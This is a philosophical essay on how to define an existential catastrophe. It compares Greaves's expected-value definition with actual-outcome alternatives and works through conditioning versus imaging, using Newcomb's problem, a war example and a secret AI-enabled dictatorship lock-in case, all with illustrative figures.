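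He argues that determinism wouldn't solve the problem. "If you had gone to the pub" doesn't specify whether you would have arrived 17 or 18 milliseconds after a given second, and a difference that small could eventually lead to different people and a very different history. Even an exact description of your movements would leave out the state of the rest of the world.

If Hájek is right, there may be no fact about how much humanity lost because someone helped the stranger. The loss was 98 if a free future would otherwise have followed, and zero if another dictatorship would have. The same difficulty arises for takeovers whenever there was an appreciable chance that another regime would have seized power anyway. Extinction is easier to classify, because as long as humanity's future would have had positive value, extinction destroyed all of it, however large. Some philosophers disagree with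 Hájek and hold that, for every act nobody performed, there is a fact about the whole history that would have followed.

Hájek's own remedy is to use probabilities instead of claims about what *would* have happened. An expected-value definition already does this, because under it we can assign a 90% chance to a free future without claiming that it would or would not have come about.

### Counting only the harm in the event itself

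We could keep the actual-outcome definition but exclude the road-crossing by counting only harm that is part of the event. Greaves calls this the intrinsicality requirement. The Boxing Day tsunami of 2004 meets it, because the deaths are part of what we mean by "the Boxing Day tsunami". Helping someone cross the road included no comparable harm, so on this view it caused an existential catastrophe but was not one.

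But the requirement also excludes the standard examples of existential catastrophe. Suppose that an extinction event kills 8 billion people and prevents a trillion others from ever living. The deaths in the event itself account for less than 1% of the lives lost. Similarly, a permanent dictatorship or a population collapse does most of its harm long after the initial takeover or collapse.

We could define the event more broadly, so that the catastrophe is the whole dictatorship, including every life under it, and not just the takeover. But this doesn't help with extinction, because people who never live are not part of any event. And if an event can include everything that follows from it for thousands of years, we need some reason not to define the road-crossing just as broadly.

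Greaves doubts that the requirement works even for ordinary disasters. COVID-19 killed people during the pandemic, but it may also have had serious educational, economic and cultural effects that lasted for years. It seems reasonable to count those effects when judging how great a catastrophe the pandemic was.

### Counting only predictable harm

A stricter reading of "brings about" seems more promising. Greaves suggests requiring the causal chain to be either reasonably robust to small changes in the initial conditions or reasonably predictable. The road-crossing meets neither condition. If the stranger had reached the kerb two seconds later, different children would have been born and the dictator might never have existed. By contrast, a regime with mass surveillance and no organised opposition would probably last even if many details of the takeover had been different.

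A chain of events can be robust without being predictable. Suppose a new chemical will reliably make everyone infertile after twenty years, but nobody has any reason to suspect it. The chain from its release to extinction is robust but, on the available evidence, unpredictable. The release therefore counts as an existential catastrophe if we require only robustness, but not if we require predictability.

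But predictability depends on someone's evidence and comes in degrees, so we would have to say whose evidence matters and how probable the loss must be. A definition in terms of expected value also requires us to choose whose evidence to use, but it lets us weigh a loss by its probability instead of treating it as predictable or not. Greaves therefore thinks that, once we require predictability, it may be more natural to define existential catastrophe by the loss of expected value.

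### The expected loss from helping

With the figures in the table, the expected value of humanity's future if someone helps the stranger is

0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 100 = 90.2.

The expected value is also 90.2 if nobody helps, so the expected loss from helping is zero. If we include the small benefit to the stranger, helping slightly increases expected value. By this test, the act was not an existential catastrophe, even if it later turns out to have led to a dictatorship.

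This result assumes that helping and not helping are equally likely to end in dictatorship. Greaves defends the assumption by symmetry, arguing that for every story in which helping the old lady leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible story in which *not* helping her does. We should therefore give the two stories equal credence, and their effects on expected value cancel. This is compatible with her claim that the actual effects are unlikely to cancel, since only one history will happen.

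Lenman objected that this reasoning depends on the principle of indifference, by which we assign equal probability to possibilities when our evidence favours none of them. In its general form, the principle leads to contradictions. If all we know is that someone is about to take a book with a single-coloured cover from a shelf, the probability of red is 1/2 when we divide the possibilities into "red" and "not red", but 1/10 when we divide them into ten colours.

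Greaves accepts that the unrestricted principle is false but thinks that some restricted version must be true. We rely on something like it when we assign a probability of 1/2 to heads for a coin we know nothing about, and so do statisticians when they start analysing a medical trial without favouring any result. *Consequentialism and cluelessness*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that we don't even need the principle. Saving a child has an expected value of one life saved, and our ignorance of the distant future gives us no reason to set against it.

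Greaves distinguishes this "simple" cluelessness from a "complex" kind, in which there are real arguments on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. Her example is a charity that distributes bednets to prevent malaria. Saving children's lives probably affects population size, and people disagree about whether a larger population would be good or bad. Here we can't pair each story about the consequences with an equally plausible opposite. In *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019), Lok Lam Yim argues that the distinction fails and that cluelessness is a more serious problem than Greaves believes. Even the road-crossing may not be perfectly symmetrical, since people who see an act of kindness might become kinder.

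But the act can fail the test even if its expected loss isn't exactly zero. Starting from an expected value of 90.2, helping would have to remove more than 45.1 to count as an existential catastrophe at α = 50%, which means raising the chance of dictatorship from 10% to over 56%. Nobody on either side of the debate has suggested that helping a stranger could raise it by anything like that much. So we can tell that helping isn't an existential catastrophe, even though uncertainty about its distant effects might make it hard to decide whether it is slightly good or slightly bad in expectation.

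Shiller gives a different reason to expect a small loss. If the world contains enough genuine chance, he argues, a routine act hardly changes the probability of large social outcomes in the far future, because countless later chance events also affect them. He illustrates this with two coins, one that lands heads 98% of the time and one that lands tails 98% of the time. We toss one coin until it lands against its bias, then switch to the other, and so on. After a hundred tosses, the chance that the last toss matches the first coin's bias is a little under 51%. The choice of starting coin therefore makes very little difference to the last toss, even though it almost settles the first.

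The argument applies to Richard and Angie too. Sparing her may have been necessary for Hitler himself to exist, but a similar dictator might have been about as likely without her. Shiller's conclusion depends on how common genuine chance events are, whereas Greaves's symmetry argument does not.

### A reason to keep the actual-outcome definition

Greaves prefers expected value but regards the actual-outcome definition as a reasonable alternative. In her conclusion, she says one could delete the word "expected" from her definition. She thinks it matters more that people make clear which definition they are using.

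One advantage of the alternative is how it treats lucky escapes. Hájek describes a psychopath who considers connecting a doomsday device that will destroy the world if a fair coin lands heads. Suppose instead that the device will destroy the world unless two fair coins both land heads. Connecting it removes 75% of humanity's expected value, so on the expected-value definition with α = 50%, the connection is an existential catastrophe. If both coins then land heads, nobody dies and life goes on as before. A defender of expected value could say that a eucatastrophe immediately made up for the catastrophe, but most people would call the episode a near miss, as it is on the actual-outcome definition.

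## Newcomb's problem: how conditioning and imaging differ

To apply an expected-value definition, we have to work out what humanity's future would be worth on the supposition that some event happens. Conditioning and imaging are two ways of supposing this. They often give the same answer, but they can disagree when an event is evidence of something it doesn't cause. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about money that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. Greaves supports her preference for imaging by comparing existential catastrophes with this puzzle.

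### Two boxes and a prediction

A transparent box contains $1,000. An opaque box contains either $1 million or nothing. You can take the opaque box alone or take both. A reliable predictor has already predicted your choice. It put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted you would take that box alone. You know all of this.

Nothing you do now can change what is in the opaque box. Taking both boxes gets you $1,000 more either way. You get $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000 if the million is there, and $1,000 instead of nothing if it isn't. But people who take one box usually leave with a million, and people who take both usually leave with a thousand.

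Assume the predictor is right about 99% of one-boxers and 99% of two-boxers, and that the two predictions are equally likely before you choose. Your two options and the two predictions give four possible worlds. The table shows the probability of each world before we suppose anything, and after we suppose, by conditioning or by imaging, that you take one box.

| World | Payoff | Before | Conditioned on taking one box | Imaged on taking one box |
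|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box, million inside | $1,000,000 | 49.5% | 99% | 50% |
| Take one box, empty | $0 | 0.5% | 1% | 50% |
| Take both, million inside | $1,001,000 | 0.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Take both, opaque box empty | $1,000 | 49.5% | 0% | 0% |

Conditioning on an event A excludes the worlds without A and gives every other world w the new probability p(w)/p(A). Taking one box has a prior probability of 50%, so the probabilities of its two worlds double. The expected payoffs are

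one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000,

both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000.

Imaging deals with each excluded world separately. In the last world in the table, you take both boxes and the opaque one is empty. If you had taken only that box, it would still have been empty, so this world's 49.5% goes to the world in which you take one empty box. The 0.5% in the third row goes to the world in which you take one box with a million inside. The expected payoffs are now

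one box: 0.5 × $1,000,000 + 0.5 × $0 = $500,000,

both boxes: 0.5 × $1,001,000 + 0.5 × $1,000 = $501,000.

The disagreement doesn't require such an accurate predictor. If the predictor is equally accurate about people who take one box and people who take both, conditioning favours taking one box whenever that accuracy exceeds 50.05%. Imaging favours taking both boxes by exactly $1,000, however likely it is that the million is in the opaque box.

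The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper called the figure from conditioning an act's "value", which measures how good it would be to learn that one will perform the act. They called the causal figure its "utility", which measures how effective the act is at getting what one wants. In evidential decision theory, the rational act is the one with the greatest value, and in causal decision theory it is the one with the greatest utility.

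The puzzle is artificial, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* notes that its structure is common. For example, a medical condition may produce both an illness and a craving. Giving in to the craving is then evidence of the illness, although it does no harm.

### From the closest world to chances

Imaging originated in work on the probability of "if" sentences. As Flaminio, Godo and Rosella explain in *Conditionals Based on Selection Functions, Modal Operators and Probabilities* (2025), Ernest Adams had linked how far we can assert "if A, then B" to the probability of B conditional on A. But David Lewis showed in 1976 that the probability of the sentence can equal that conditional probability only under very restrictive assumptions. He introduced imaging to get around this result.

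In Lewis's version, all the probability of each excluded world moves to the single closest (most similar) world in which A happens. The probability of "if A happened, B would happen" is then the probability of B after imaging on A. In Newcomb's problem, "if I took one box, I would get a million" is true in the two worlds where the million is in the box. Their combined probability is 50%, which is also the probability of getting a million after imaging on taking one box.

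This works less well if chance is involved. Suppose nobody tosses a particular coin. Among the worlds in which someone does, it is hard to see why one with heads should be closer than one with tails. In *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow describes a bet that costs $100 and pays $1 if a coin lands heads. If there is no fact about how the coin would land, "you would win" and "you would lose" are both false at every world, so each has a probability of zero. A theory that weights the payoffs by those probabilities gives the bet a value of zero, and therefore permits you to buy it even though you are certain to lose at least $99.

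Peter Gärdenfors's generalisation of 1982 allows an excluded world to divide its probability among several others. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Letters from Long Ago*, sets out the general scheme. In the notation used here, the probability of a world w after imaging on A is

p_A(w) = Σ_v p(v) · I(v,A)(w).

The sum runs over every world v, and I(v,A)(w) is the share of v's probability that goes to w. The shares from each v add up to 1, and only worlds in which A happens receive any. In Newcomb's problem, the world in which you take one empty box keeps its own 0.5% and receives 49.5% from the world in which you take both boxes and the opaque one is empty:

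0.005 × 1 + 0.495 × 1 = 0.5.

The general formula doesn't specify the shares. Ordinary conditioning is a special case, in which every world divides its probability among the A-worlds in proportion to how probable they already were. In Newcomb's problem, those shares would be 99% and 1%, and one-boxing would again be worth $990,000. So a definition of existential catastrophe that specified only "imaging" could give either answer.

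Howard Sobel's rule removes this freedom. The share that v sends to w is the chance, in v, that w would come about if A happened. A world where nobody tosses the coin sends half its probability to heads and half to tails, so Gallow's bet is worth −$99.50. Greaves uses a rule of this kind and calls it counterfactual imaging.

Under Sobel's rule, the calculation has two steps. For each way the world might be, we work out how good the future would be on average if the event happened there. We then average these values, weighting each by how likely it is that the world is that way.

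### Keeping the past fixed

Sobel's rule relies on statements about what would be the case if A were true, which we can understand in two ways. Gallow imagines someone who took both boxes from a perfect predictor and left with $1,000. We could say that if she had taken one box, the predictor would have foreseen it and she would have got $1 million. We could also say that the box was already empty, so she would have got nothing. Both can sound true to many people.

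"The predictor would have foreseen it" is a backtracking counterfactual, because it reasons from the choice back to a different earlier prediction. If we allowed such reasoning with the 99% accurate predictor, each excluded world would send 99% of its probability to the world where you take one box and find a million. The world where you take one empty box would receive the other 1%. That world would end up with a probability of

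0.005 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.01,

exactly as in conditioning. The expected payoffs would again be $990,000 and $11,000.

So imaging can separate causes from evidence only if we rule out backtracking. Greaves needs the same restriction for events such as the discovery of a secret lock-in. Without it, the discovery would seem to cause the lock-in.

When we ask what an event would bring about, we are asking about its effects. Its causes are not among its effects, even if we can learn a lot about them from the event, so the restriction isn't an arbitrary preference for the past.

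### A war that is also bad news

In Newcomb's problem, the choice has almost no effect beyond the $1,000. A real catastrophe would probably do great harm and also be evidence about the world in which it happened. Imaging has to include the harm and leave out that evidence.

Suppose that civilisation is either resilient or fragile, with a probability of 50% each. In a resilient civilisation, a global war has a 2% chance of happening. The future is worth 100 without the war and 70 with it. In a fragile civilisation, war has an 18% chance, and the future is worth 80 without it and 20 with it. Extinction is worth 0. These figures are invented. As things stand, the expected value is

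0.5 × (0.98 × 100 + 0.02 × 70) + 0.5 × (0.82 × 80 + 0.18 × 20) = 84.3.

Conditioning on war also raises the probability that civilisation is fragile from 50% to 90%, because nine-tenths of the probability of war comes from fragile worlds. The expected value is then 0.1 × 70 + 0.9 × 20 = 25, a loss of 70%, which makes the war an existential catastrophe at α = 50%.

If we image on war, the probability of peaceful resilient worlds moves to resilient worlds with a war, and the probability of peaceful fragile worlds moves to fragile worlds with a war, so the probability of fragility stays at 50%. The expected value is 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 20 = 45, a loss of about 47%, so the war narrowly fails the test.

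Imaging gives a better account of what the war would do. Some of the fall from 84.3 to 25 comes from learning that we probably live in a fragile civilisation. Preventing the war wouldn't make that civilisation stronger, so counting this part of the fall as a loss from war is misleading. Conditioning could also understate the loss from an event that did great harm but was most likely in worlds with otherwise excellent prospects.

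Lewis's *Causal decision theory* (1981) provides a way to do this calculation without asking which worlds are closest. He divides the possibilities into "dependency hypotheses". Each is as complete a statement as possible of how the things an agent cares about do and don't depend causally on what the agent does. An option's expected utility is

U(A) = Σ_K p(K) · V(AK),

where p(K) is the probability of each hypothesis and V(AK) is the expected value if the hypothesis is true and the agent does A. We keep the probabilities of the hypotheses fixed and condition only within each one.

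In Newcomb's problem, one hypothesis is that you get $1,000,000 by taking one box and $1,001,000 by taking both. The other is that you get nothing by taking one box and $1,000 by taking both. If each hypothesis has a probability of 50%, the expected values are $500,000 for one box and $501,000 for both, the same as with imaging. The resilient and fragile civilisations play the same role in the war example as these hypotheses do here, if we apply Lewis's idea to events in general and not just to actions.

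Statisticians and computer scientists usually make the distinction with Judea Pearl's do-operator. Pearl's *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions* (1994; online 2013) compares observing a certain barometer reading with forcing the barometer to show it. We may infer from the observation that a storm is coming, but we learn nothing about the weather by tampering with the barometer.

Pearl represents a situation by a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. To calculate the result of forcing a variable to take some value, we cut the arrows into that variable and leave the rest of the diagram unchanged. This is equivalent to dividing the probability of each combination that includes the forced value by the probability of that value given its causes. In the war example, "fragile and war" has a probability of 9% and "resilient and war" has 1%. The probability of war is 18% if fragile and 2% if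 resilient, so dividing gives 50% for each, as with imaging.

### Worlds where the event already happens

So far, worlds where the event happens have kept all of their original probability. This condition, called centering, is implicit in Greaves's description, which redistributes only the probability of worlds where the event does not happen.

Centering can conflict with Sobel's rule. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and it will in fact land heads. Under centering, supposing that the coin is tossed leaves this world's probability where it is. If we apply Sobel's rule using the ordinary chances just before the toss, half of that probability should move to a world where the coin lands tails.

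Rabinowicz reports that Sobel found *weak* centering very plausible, which requires a world where the event happens to keep some of its probability but not necessarily all of it. Sobel doubted full centering because it treats events that happen differently from events that don't. If we may say only what *could* have followed from a toss that nobody made, perhaps we should be equally cautious about a toss that somebody made.

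Conditioning and imaging agree in ordinary cases. Suppose there is a 50% chance that someone will run an experiment, and that the experiment, if run, has a 50% chance of wiping out humanity. Without unusual evidence, the evaluator gives 25% to each result of running it. Conditioning on the experiment being run then gives extinction a probability of 50%, as does imaging, with or without centering.

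Conditioning and imaging differ here only if the evaluator has something like clairvoyance. Suppose she knows that the experiment has a 50% chance of causing extinction if it happens, but somehow has advance knowledge of the result that makes her 80% confident it will go badly. She gives 40% to extinction from the experiment, 10% to a safe experiment and 50% to no experiment. Conditioning on the experiment makes extinction 80% likely. Imaging with centering divides the 50% for no experiment equally between extinction and a safe experiment, so the probability of extinction is 40% + 25% = 65%. Imaging by Sobel's rule without centering gives 50%.

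If survival is worth 100 and extinction 0, the expected value as things stand is 60. The loss of expected value is 67% with conditioning, 42% with centered imaging and 17% with uncentered imaging. Lewis's formula agrees with conditioning because this case has only one dependency hypothesis, and he conditions within it. Lewis thought cases like this were much more problematic for decision theory than Newcomb's problem.

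Rabinowicz thinks we should keep centering and change the notion of chance. His "centered chances" depend on what happens after the event as well as before it. If an experiment in fact kills everyone, its centered chance of doing so was 1, however unlikely that looked beforehand. He finds this theory philosophically more satisfactory but says that its practical advice differs only in rather peculiar cases. Few people evaluating existential risks can foresee the results of chance processes, so the choice will seldom affect whether an event counts as a catastrophe.

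### Vague closeness and missing chances

A more practical difficulty is deciding where each excluded world's probability should go. Pearl complains that imaging leaves the choice of closest worlds "almost unconstrained". Flaminio and colleagues list formal conditions that philosophers have placed on this choice, such as that the event must happen in the chosen worlds, but we can't work out how a nuclear war would go from conditions like this one.

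Suppose that humanity's future is worth 74 as things stand, and that it would be worth 56 after a regional nuclear war and 34 after a global one. We want to know whether "a nuclear war" would be an existential catastrophe at α = 50%, which requires a value below 37. If a share s of the probability goes to global wars, the expected value is

34s + 56(1 − s) = 56 − 22s.

This is below 37 only if s is more than about 86%. If "closest" means "involving the least change", regional wars should receive most of the probability, so the answer is no. Someone who thinks any nuclear exchange would almost certainly spread could answer yes.

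Sobel's rule makes this less arbitrary by replacing similarity with chance. We then ask how likely it is that a war starting in present circumstances would spread, a factual question that strategists already argue about. Pearl takes a similar approach, using the causal mechanisms of the case to work out what would change. If the description of the event is still too vague, we can assess regional and global war separately.

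This reply assumes that the relevant chances exist. James Joyce, who defends a version of causal decision theory based on imaging, doubts that they always do. In an example that Gallow quotes, Joyce asks what the chance is that, if you had one more child than you ever actually have, she would become a dentist. He says there is no answer, because the actual facts don't make any particular figure reasonable. Questions about how people would live centuries after a disaster seem at least as hard.

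Joyce's solution is to use the chances that do exist to set limits on an outcome's imaged probability. That probability must be at least the average chance that the outcome would occur, and at most 1 minus the average chance that it would not occur. A possibility in which the outcome has no definite chance adds nothing to either average, so the two limits move apart.

Suppose again that the future is worth 74 as things stand. After a collapse of civilisation, it would be worth 100 if humanity recovered and 0 if not. An evaluator gives 80% to hypotheses on which the chance of recovery would be 15%, and 20% to hypotheses on which it would have no definite value. The limits for the probability of recovery are then

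0.8 × 0.15 = 12% and 1 − 0.8 × 0.85 = 32%.

The expected value after a collapse is between 12 and 32. The loss is therefore between 57% and 84%, so the collapse is an existential catastrophe at α = 50% but not at α = 90%. Imaging cannot always settle whether an event is an existential catastrophe, because the range can be too wide, but that seems acceptable for a definition that already allows α to be vague.

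### Whether one-boxers have to reject imaging

Many philosophers think that imaging gives the wrong answer in Newcomb's problem itself. Terry Horgan and Paul Horwich, for example, have argued for taking one box. The main argument for this is that people who take one box end up richer. Some add that if the predictor is certain to be right, the choice is between a million dollars and a thousand.

Causal decision theorists reply that the problem rewards irrationality. Even someone who leaves with $1 million would have got $1,000 more by taking both boxes. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, causal decision theorists can still agree that it would be wise to become the sort of person who takes one box, if there is time before the predictor makes a forecast. On their view, becoming that sort of person would be rational even though taking one box is not.

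This dispute seems to threaten Greaves's argument. She uses the two-box verdict to motivate imaging, although she says only that it is "arguably" the one we want. If we should take one box, perhaps we should also define existential catastrophe by conditioning.

But the argument for taking one box is about what to choose, not what an event "brings about". Most one-boxers can agree that the predictor, not their choice, put the million in the box, and still think that a rational person chooses whatever would be the best news.

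The following example shows how someone could combine these views. Suppose planners in our state and a rival state think so alike that the two states have a 95% chance of making the same decision about whether to build a new weapon, but neither state can influence the other's decision. Each state is as likely to build the weapon as not. Whatever our state does, the chance of a catastrophic war is 30% if the rival builds the weapon and 4% if it doesn't.

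If our state builds the weapon, the conditional probability of war is 0.95 × 30% + 0.05 × 4% = 28.7%. If it doesn't, the probability is 5.3%. An evidential decision theorist would therefore see a strong reason not to build it. With imaging, the probability of war is 17% either way.

Both theorists can agree that war would be the existential catastrophe and that our building the weapon would not. They can both use imaging to assess what war would do to humanity's future, yet disagree about whether our state should choose the act that would be evidence that war was not already on its way. War isn't one of our state's options, so a theory about choosing among options doesn't determine whether war counts as an existential catastrophe.

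The belief that we should take one box isn't by itself a reason to reject imaging here, but some people could have other reasons. Some critics of causal decision theory object to all appeals to causation because they think nobody has defined it in terms of things we can observe. They would have the same objection to imaging in a definition of catastrophe. Someone could also want a single method of supposing things for every purpose, and accept the odd classifications that follow.

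### Causing a loss and making a difference

A recent dispute in decision theory bears on whether "causes", in Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition, means the same as Greaves's "brings about". In 2023, Brian Hedden argued that *counterfactual* decision theory, which asks what would happen if we acted a certain way, differs from causal decision theory and is better. Gallow replied that almost all the founders of causal decision theory had used counterfactuals from the start, and that Brian Skyrms, the exception, accepted a counterfactual version of his theory.

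In one of Hedden's examples, you want a window broken, and someone has already thrown a rock that will break it. If you throw your own rock, it will knock the other one aside and break the window, and you will have wasted some energy. Your throw would *cause* the window to break, but the window would break anyway, so you have no reason to throw. Hedden concludes that we shouldn't judge acts by how likely they are to cause good results.

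Gallow accepts the verdict about the window but says causal decision theory never implied otherwise. He distinguishes *token causation*, the relation between your throw and the breaking, from *causal influence*, whether your choice makes a difference to whether the window breaks. Token causation matters for blame, and you would owe the owner a new window. Despite some careless wording by its founders, Gallow thinks causal decision theory is about causal influence, which matters for what you can control.

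Greaves's "brings about" has to express influence in this sense. Suppose a junta seizes permanent control of the world, and a second junta would almost certainly have done so an hour later. As before, let a free future be worth 100, a dictatorship 2 and extinction 0. For an evaluator who was 99% sure that the second coup would succeed if the first didn't happen, the future was worth at most 2.98 before the first coup and is worth 2 after it. The first junta caused the dictatorship and deserves the blame for it, but its coup removed at most a third of humanity's expected value, so by Greaves's test it was not an existential catastrophe relative to that evaluator. Someone who knew nothing of the second junta could reasonably call it an existential catastrophe.

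Reading "causes" in the 2015 definition as token causation gives a different result for anyone who thinks the first coup caused the loss. But that reading is hard to apply to *expected* value, because an event can't act on an average the way a rock acts on a window. It is more natural to say that the event makes a difference to the average, which is what imaging measures.

Another of Hedden's cases concerns things that an act includes but doesn't cause. If you enjoy walking, going for a walk doesn't *cause* you to get what you want, because the walk is what you want. Hedden suspects that causal decision theory must leave out the walk's value. Gallow answers that the theory evaluates whole outcomes, which include the act as well as its effects. Greaves's formula also evaluates whole outcomes, since V assigns a value to each complete possible world. The formula therefore counts the loss of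 all later generations whether human extinction causes that loss or simply consists in it.

The hardest case involves determinism, the view that the laws of nature and the initial state of the universe fix everything that happens. You must choose between two bets on Q, the proposition that the laws and the initial state entail that you take bet A. Bet A costs $10, bet B costs $1, and each pays $11 if Q is true. If the world is deterministic, Q is true if you take A, so you gain $1, and false if you take B, so you lose $1. Yet B seems better whether or not Q is true, because it costs less and pays the same. Hedden argues that causal decision theory therefore recommends B, and that his own theory correctly recommends A.

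Gallow replies that "B is better if Q is true" compares A with something impossible, since nobody can take B when the laws and the initial state entail taking A. Causal decision theory's recommendation depends on how we imagine a different choice in a deterministic world. Some philosophers suppose a tiny violation of the actual laws just before the choice. Gallow calculates that Lewis's theory then recommends A if you are more than 9/11 confident that you will take it, and B if you are less confident. Others suppose a microscopic difference in the distant past, in which case the theory always recommends A. In Gallow's view, Hedden's theory does no better, because it relies on the same counterfactuals.

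On one of these approaches the past does change, but too little for anyone to notice until the moment of choice. The change doesn't alter what the predictor forecast or whether civilisation was already fragile, so it doesn't undermine the ban on backtracking. We can therefore keep the large-scale history fixed when working out what a war would bring about, without deciding how the microscopic details of that history would have to differ. Gallow, in *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, tries to avoid changing either the past or the laws. Sandgren and Williamson, in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, defend the use of counterfactuals in deliberation but think that deterministic cases require more care about which counterfactuals are relevant. Their disagreement matters for bets about the laws of nature, but it is unlikely to affect whether a pandemic or a dictatorship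 would be an existential catastrophe.

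## A secret lock-in and its discovery: bad news or catastrophe

In 2015, readers discussing Cotton-Barratt and Ord's report on the online forum LessWrong raised a problem for the expected-value definition. One commenter imagined that we think a comet impact unlikely, and then become nearly certain that a comet will kill all or most of us unless we act. If expected value depends on what we know, it falls sharply when we find the comet, so the discovery itself would be a catastrophe and something to avoid. The commenter concluded that "expected value" should reflect the actual probability that such a comet exists, not what we know about it.

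A participant called VAuroch made the point more generally. People who don't know about a danger have high expectations for the future, and when they learn of it, their expectations drop, which meets the definition. Someone replied that this sounded like evidential decision theory, and that by the same argument we should keep expected value high by "avoiding looking into existential risks". VAuroch agreed, and criticized the paper for not distinguishing such discoveries from actual catastrophes.

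One of the authors replied that they had specified objective probabilities to stop such discoveries from counting. Greaves can't give that answer, because she prefers evidential probabilities, which change whenever the evaluator learns something. She has to interpret "brings about" in a way that excludes discoveries.

### A regime that nobody can overthrow

Greaves tests her definition on a case she calls "Secret lock-in". A totalitarian dictatorship takes over the world and makes life grim for almost everyone. People organise a resistance and hope to overthrow the regime within their lifetimes. But powerful AI technology has made the regime permanent, and only its inner core knows this. Humanity may spend the rest of its existence hoping for a recovery that will never come, and that hope will be rational given the evidence it has.

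Now suppose humanity finds out, a possible event that Greaves calls D. Her intuition is that the existential catastrophe happened when the dictatorship took over, and that in D people would merely learn about it.

She gives no figures, so the following ones are invented. People living under the regime think there is a 10% chance of lock-in (L). The future is worth 5 if the regime is locked in. If it isn't, the resistance eventually wins and the future is worth 100. Extinction is worth 0. The chance that compelling evidence of lock-in comes out is 50% if the regime is locked in and 0.1% if it isn't, since someone might forge or misread a document. The expected value is

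0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 100 = 90.5.

On the temporal reading of "brings about", an event is an existential catastrophe if it causes the evaluator's expected value to fall far enough over time. Suppose people initially give the dictatorship's takeover a 10% chance, and a future without it is worth 100. Their expected value is 99.05. It falls to 90.5 when the dictatorship takes over, a loss of 9%. If they discover the lock-in, it falls to about 6.7, a loss of 93% of what remained. So the discovery counts as an existential catastrophe and the takeover does not.

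The result is worse if the evidence never comes out. Expected value then stays at about 90 for as long as people have reason to hope, so by this measure no catastrophe ever occurs, even though humanity has lost nearly everything.

The temporal reading also fails for extinction, the clearest example of an existential catastrophe. As Greaves points out, extinction doesn't make the evaluator more pessimistic, because it kills her. We could instead use the evidence of an outside observer who would survive, such as an alien astronomer, but one who knew no more about the regime than the public does would make the same mistakes about the takeover and the discovery.

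Conditioning and imaging don't depend on anyone noticing the event, because both simply give it a probability of 1.

### Conditioning and imaging on the discovery

The table shows four possible worlds, with their probabilities before and after we suppose that compelling evidence of lock-in comes out.

| World | Value | Before | Conditioned on D | Imaged on D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lock-in, evidence comes out | 5 | 5% | 98.2% | 10% |
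| Lock-in, no evidence | 5 | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| No lock-in, misleading evidence comes out | 100 | 0.09% | 1.8% | 90% |
| No lock-in, no evidence | 100 | 89.91% | 0% | 0% |
| **Expected value** | | 90.5 | 6.7 | 90.5 |

The total probability of D is 5.09%, and nearly all of it comes from worlds with lock-in. Conditioning therefore raises the probability of lock-in from 10% to 5/5.09, or about 98.2%. The expected value becomes

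0.982 × 5 + 0.018 × 100 = 6.7,

a loss of 93%. On a definition that uses conditioning, D is an existential catastrophe even at α = 90%.

The same is true of events other than discoveries. As Greaves says, anything that would be strong evidence of an existential catastrophe tends to count as one if we use conditioning. Suppose the regime lifts the night-time curfew, which it would be 500 times more likely to do if it knew that no uprising could succeed. Lifting the curfew makes people's lives slightly better, but it is as strong a sign of lock-in as the leaked evidence, so it also removes 93% of expected value.

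The evidence doesn't have to be that strong. With a 10% prior probability of lock-in, an event passes the test at α = 50% if it is more than about 12 times as likely with lock-in as without it. At α = 90%, it has to be about 200 times as likely. The evidence would be weaker if the regime often bluffed about being invincible. If convincing signs of lock-in had a 10% chance of appearing even without it, they would be only five times as likely with lock-in, and seeing them would lower expected value by 27%.

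Imaging gives a different answer because the discovery doesn't cause the lock-in. If evidence of lock-in came out in a world where the regime could be overthrown, the regime could still be overthrown, and the evidence would be misleading. Imaging therefore moves the 89.91% in the last row to the row above it, and the 5% for undetected lock-in to the world where people detect it. The probability of lock-in stays at 10% and expected value stays at 90.5, so D is not an existential catastrophe.

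The imaged probabilities measure what difference the evidence would make, whichever kind of regime people turn out to live under, not what people should believe on seeing it. That is why supposing the discovery can leave a 90% probability that the evidence is false, even though nobody who really saw the evidence should believe that.

Greaves bans backtracking, which excludes a line of reasoning she calls tempting, "If humanity discovered lock-in, the dictatorship would probably be locked in." A participant in the 2015 discussion of Cotton-Barratt and Ord had made a similar suggestion without mentioning imaging. The participant suggested that we can use what the present agent expects on the supposition that the bad news arrives, rather than the expected value that a future agent would calculate after getting it. The two figures can differ if the agent "deals with counterfactuals in a sensible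 way".

### A discovery has to be capable of being wrong

Greaves describes D in two ways without commenting on the difference. She introduces it as humanity's discovering *that* the lock-in has occurred, but when she applies imaging, she describes it as humanity's discovering compelling *evidence* of lock-in. The difference matters because nobody can discover that a regime is locked in unless it is. If we take the first description literally, every world in which D happens is a world with lock-in. Imaging on D then gives lock-in a probability of 1 and reduces expected value from 90.5 to 5, a loss of 94%. Banning backtracking doesn't change this, because the lock-in is now part of what we are supposing.

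So imaging produces the verdict she wants only if we describe the discovery in a way that leaves open whether it is correct. This requirement seems reasonable. The word "hangover" describes a headache partly by its cause, and if we want to know the harm the headache does, we shouldn't count the harm done by the drinking. For the same reason, we should ask what would happen if certain documents became public, not what would happen if people learned the truth about the regime. But we have to choose the description before imaging, and the definition includes no rule for choosing it.

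### News that changes the future

So far, D has had no effect on how good the future is. Real news has effects, and imaging includes them.

The most obvious effect of D is despair. If people became convinced that resistance was hopeless, they might stop resisting a regime that they could have overthrown. Suppose that this would happen in 30% of the worlds without lock-in, and that the dictatorship would then last for good. The average value of those worlds falls from 100 to 71.5, and the expected value after imaging on D is

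0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 71.5 = 64.9.

The loss is now 28%. If despair ended the resistance in more than about 53% of the worlds without lock-in, D would be an existential catastrophe at α = 50%. Greaves's intuition that the discovery is only bad news therefore depends on despair ending the resistance less often than that.

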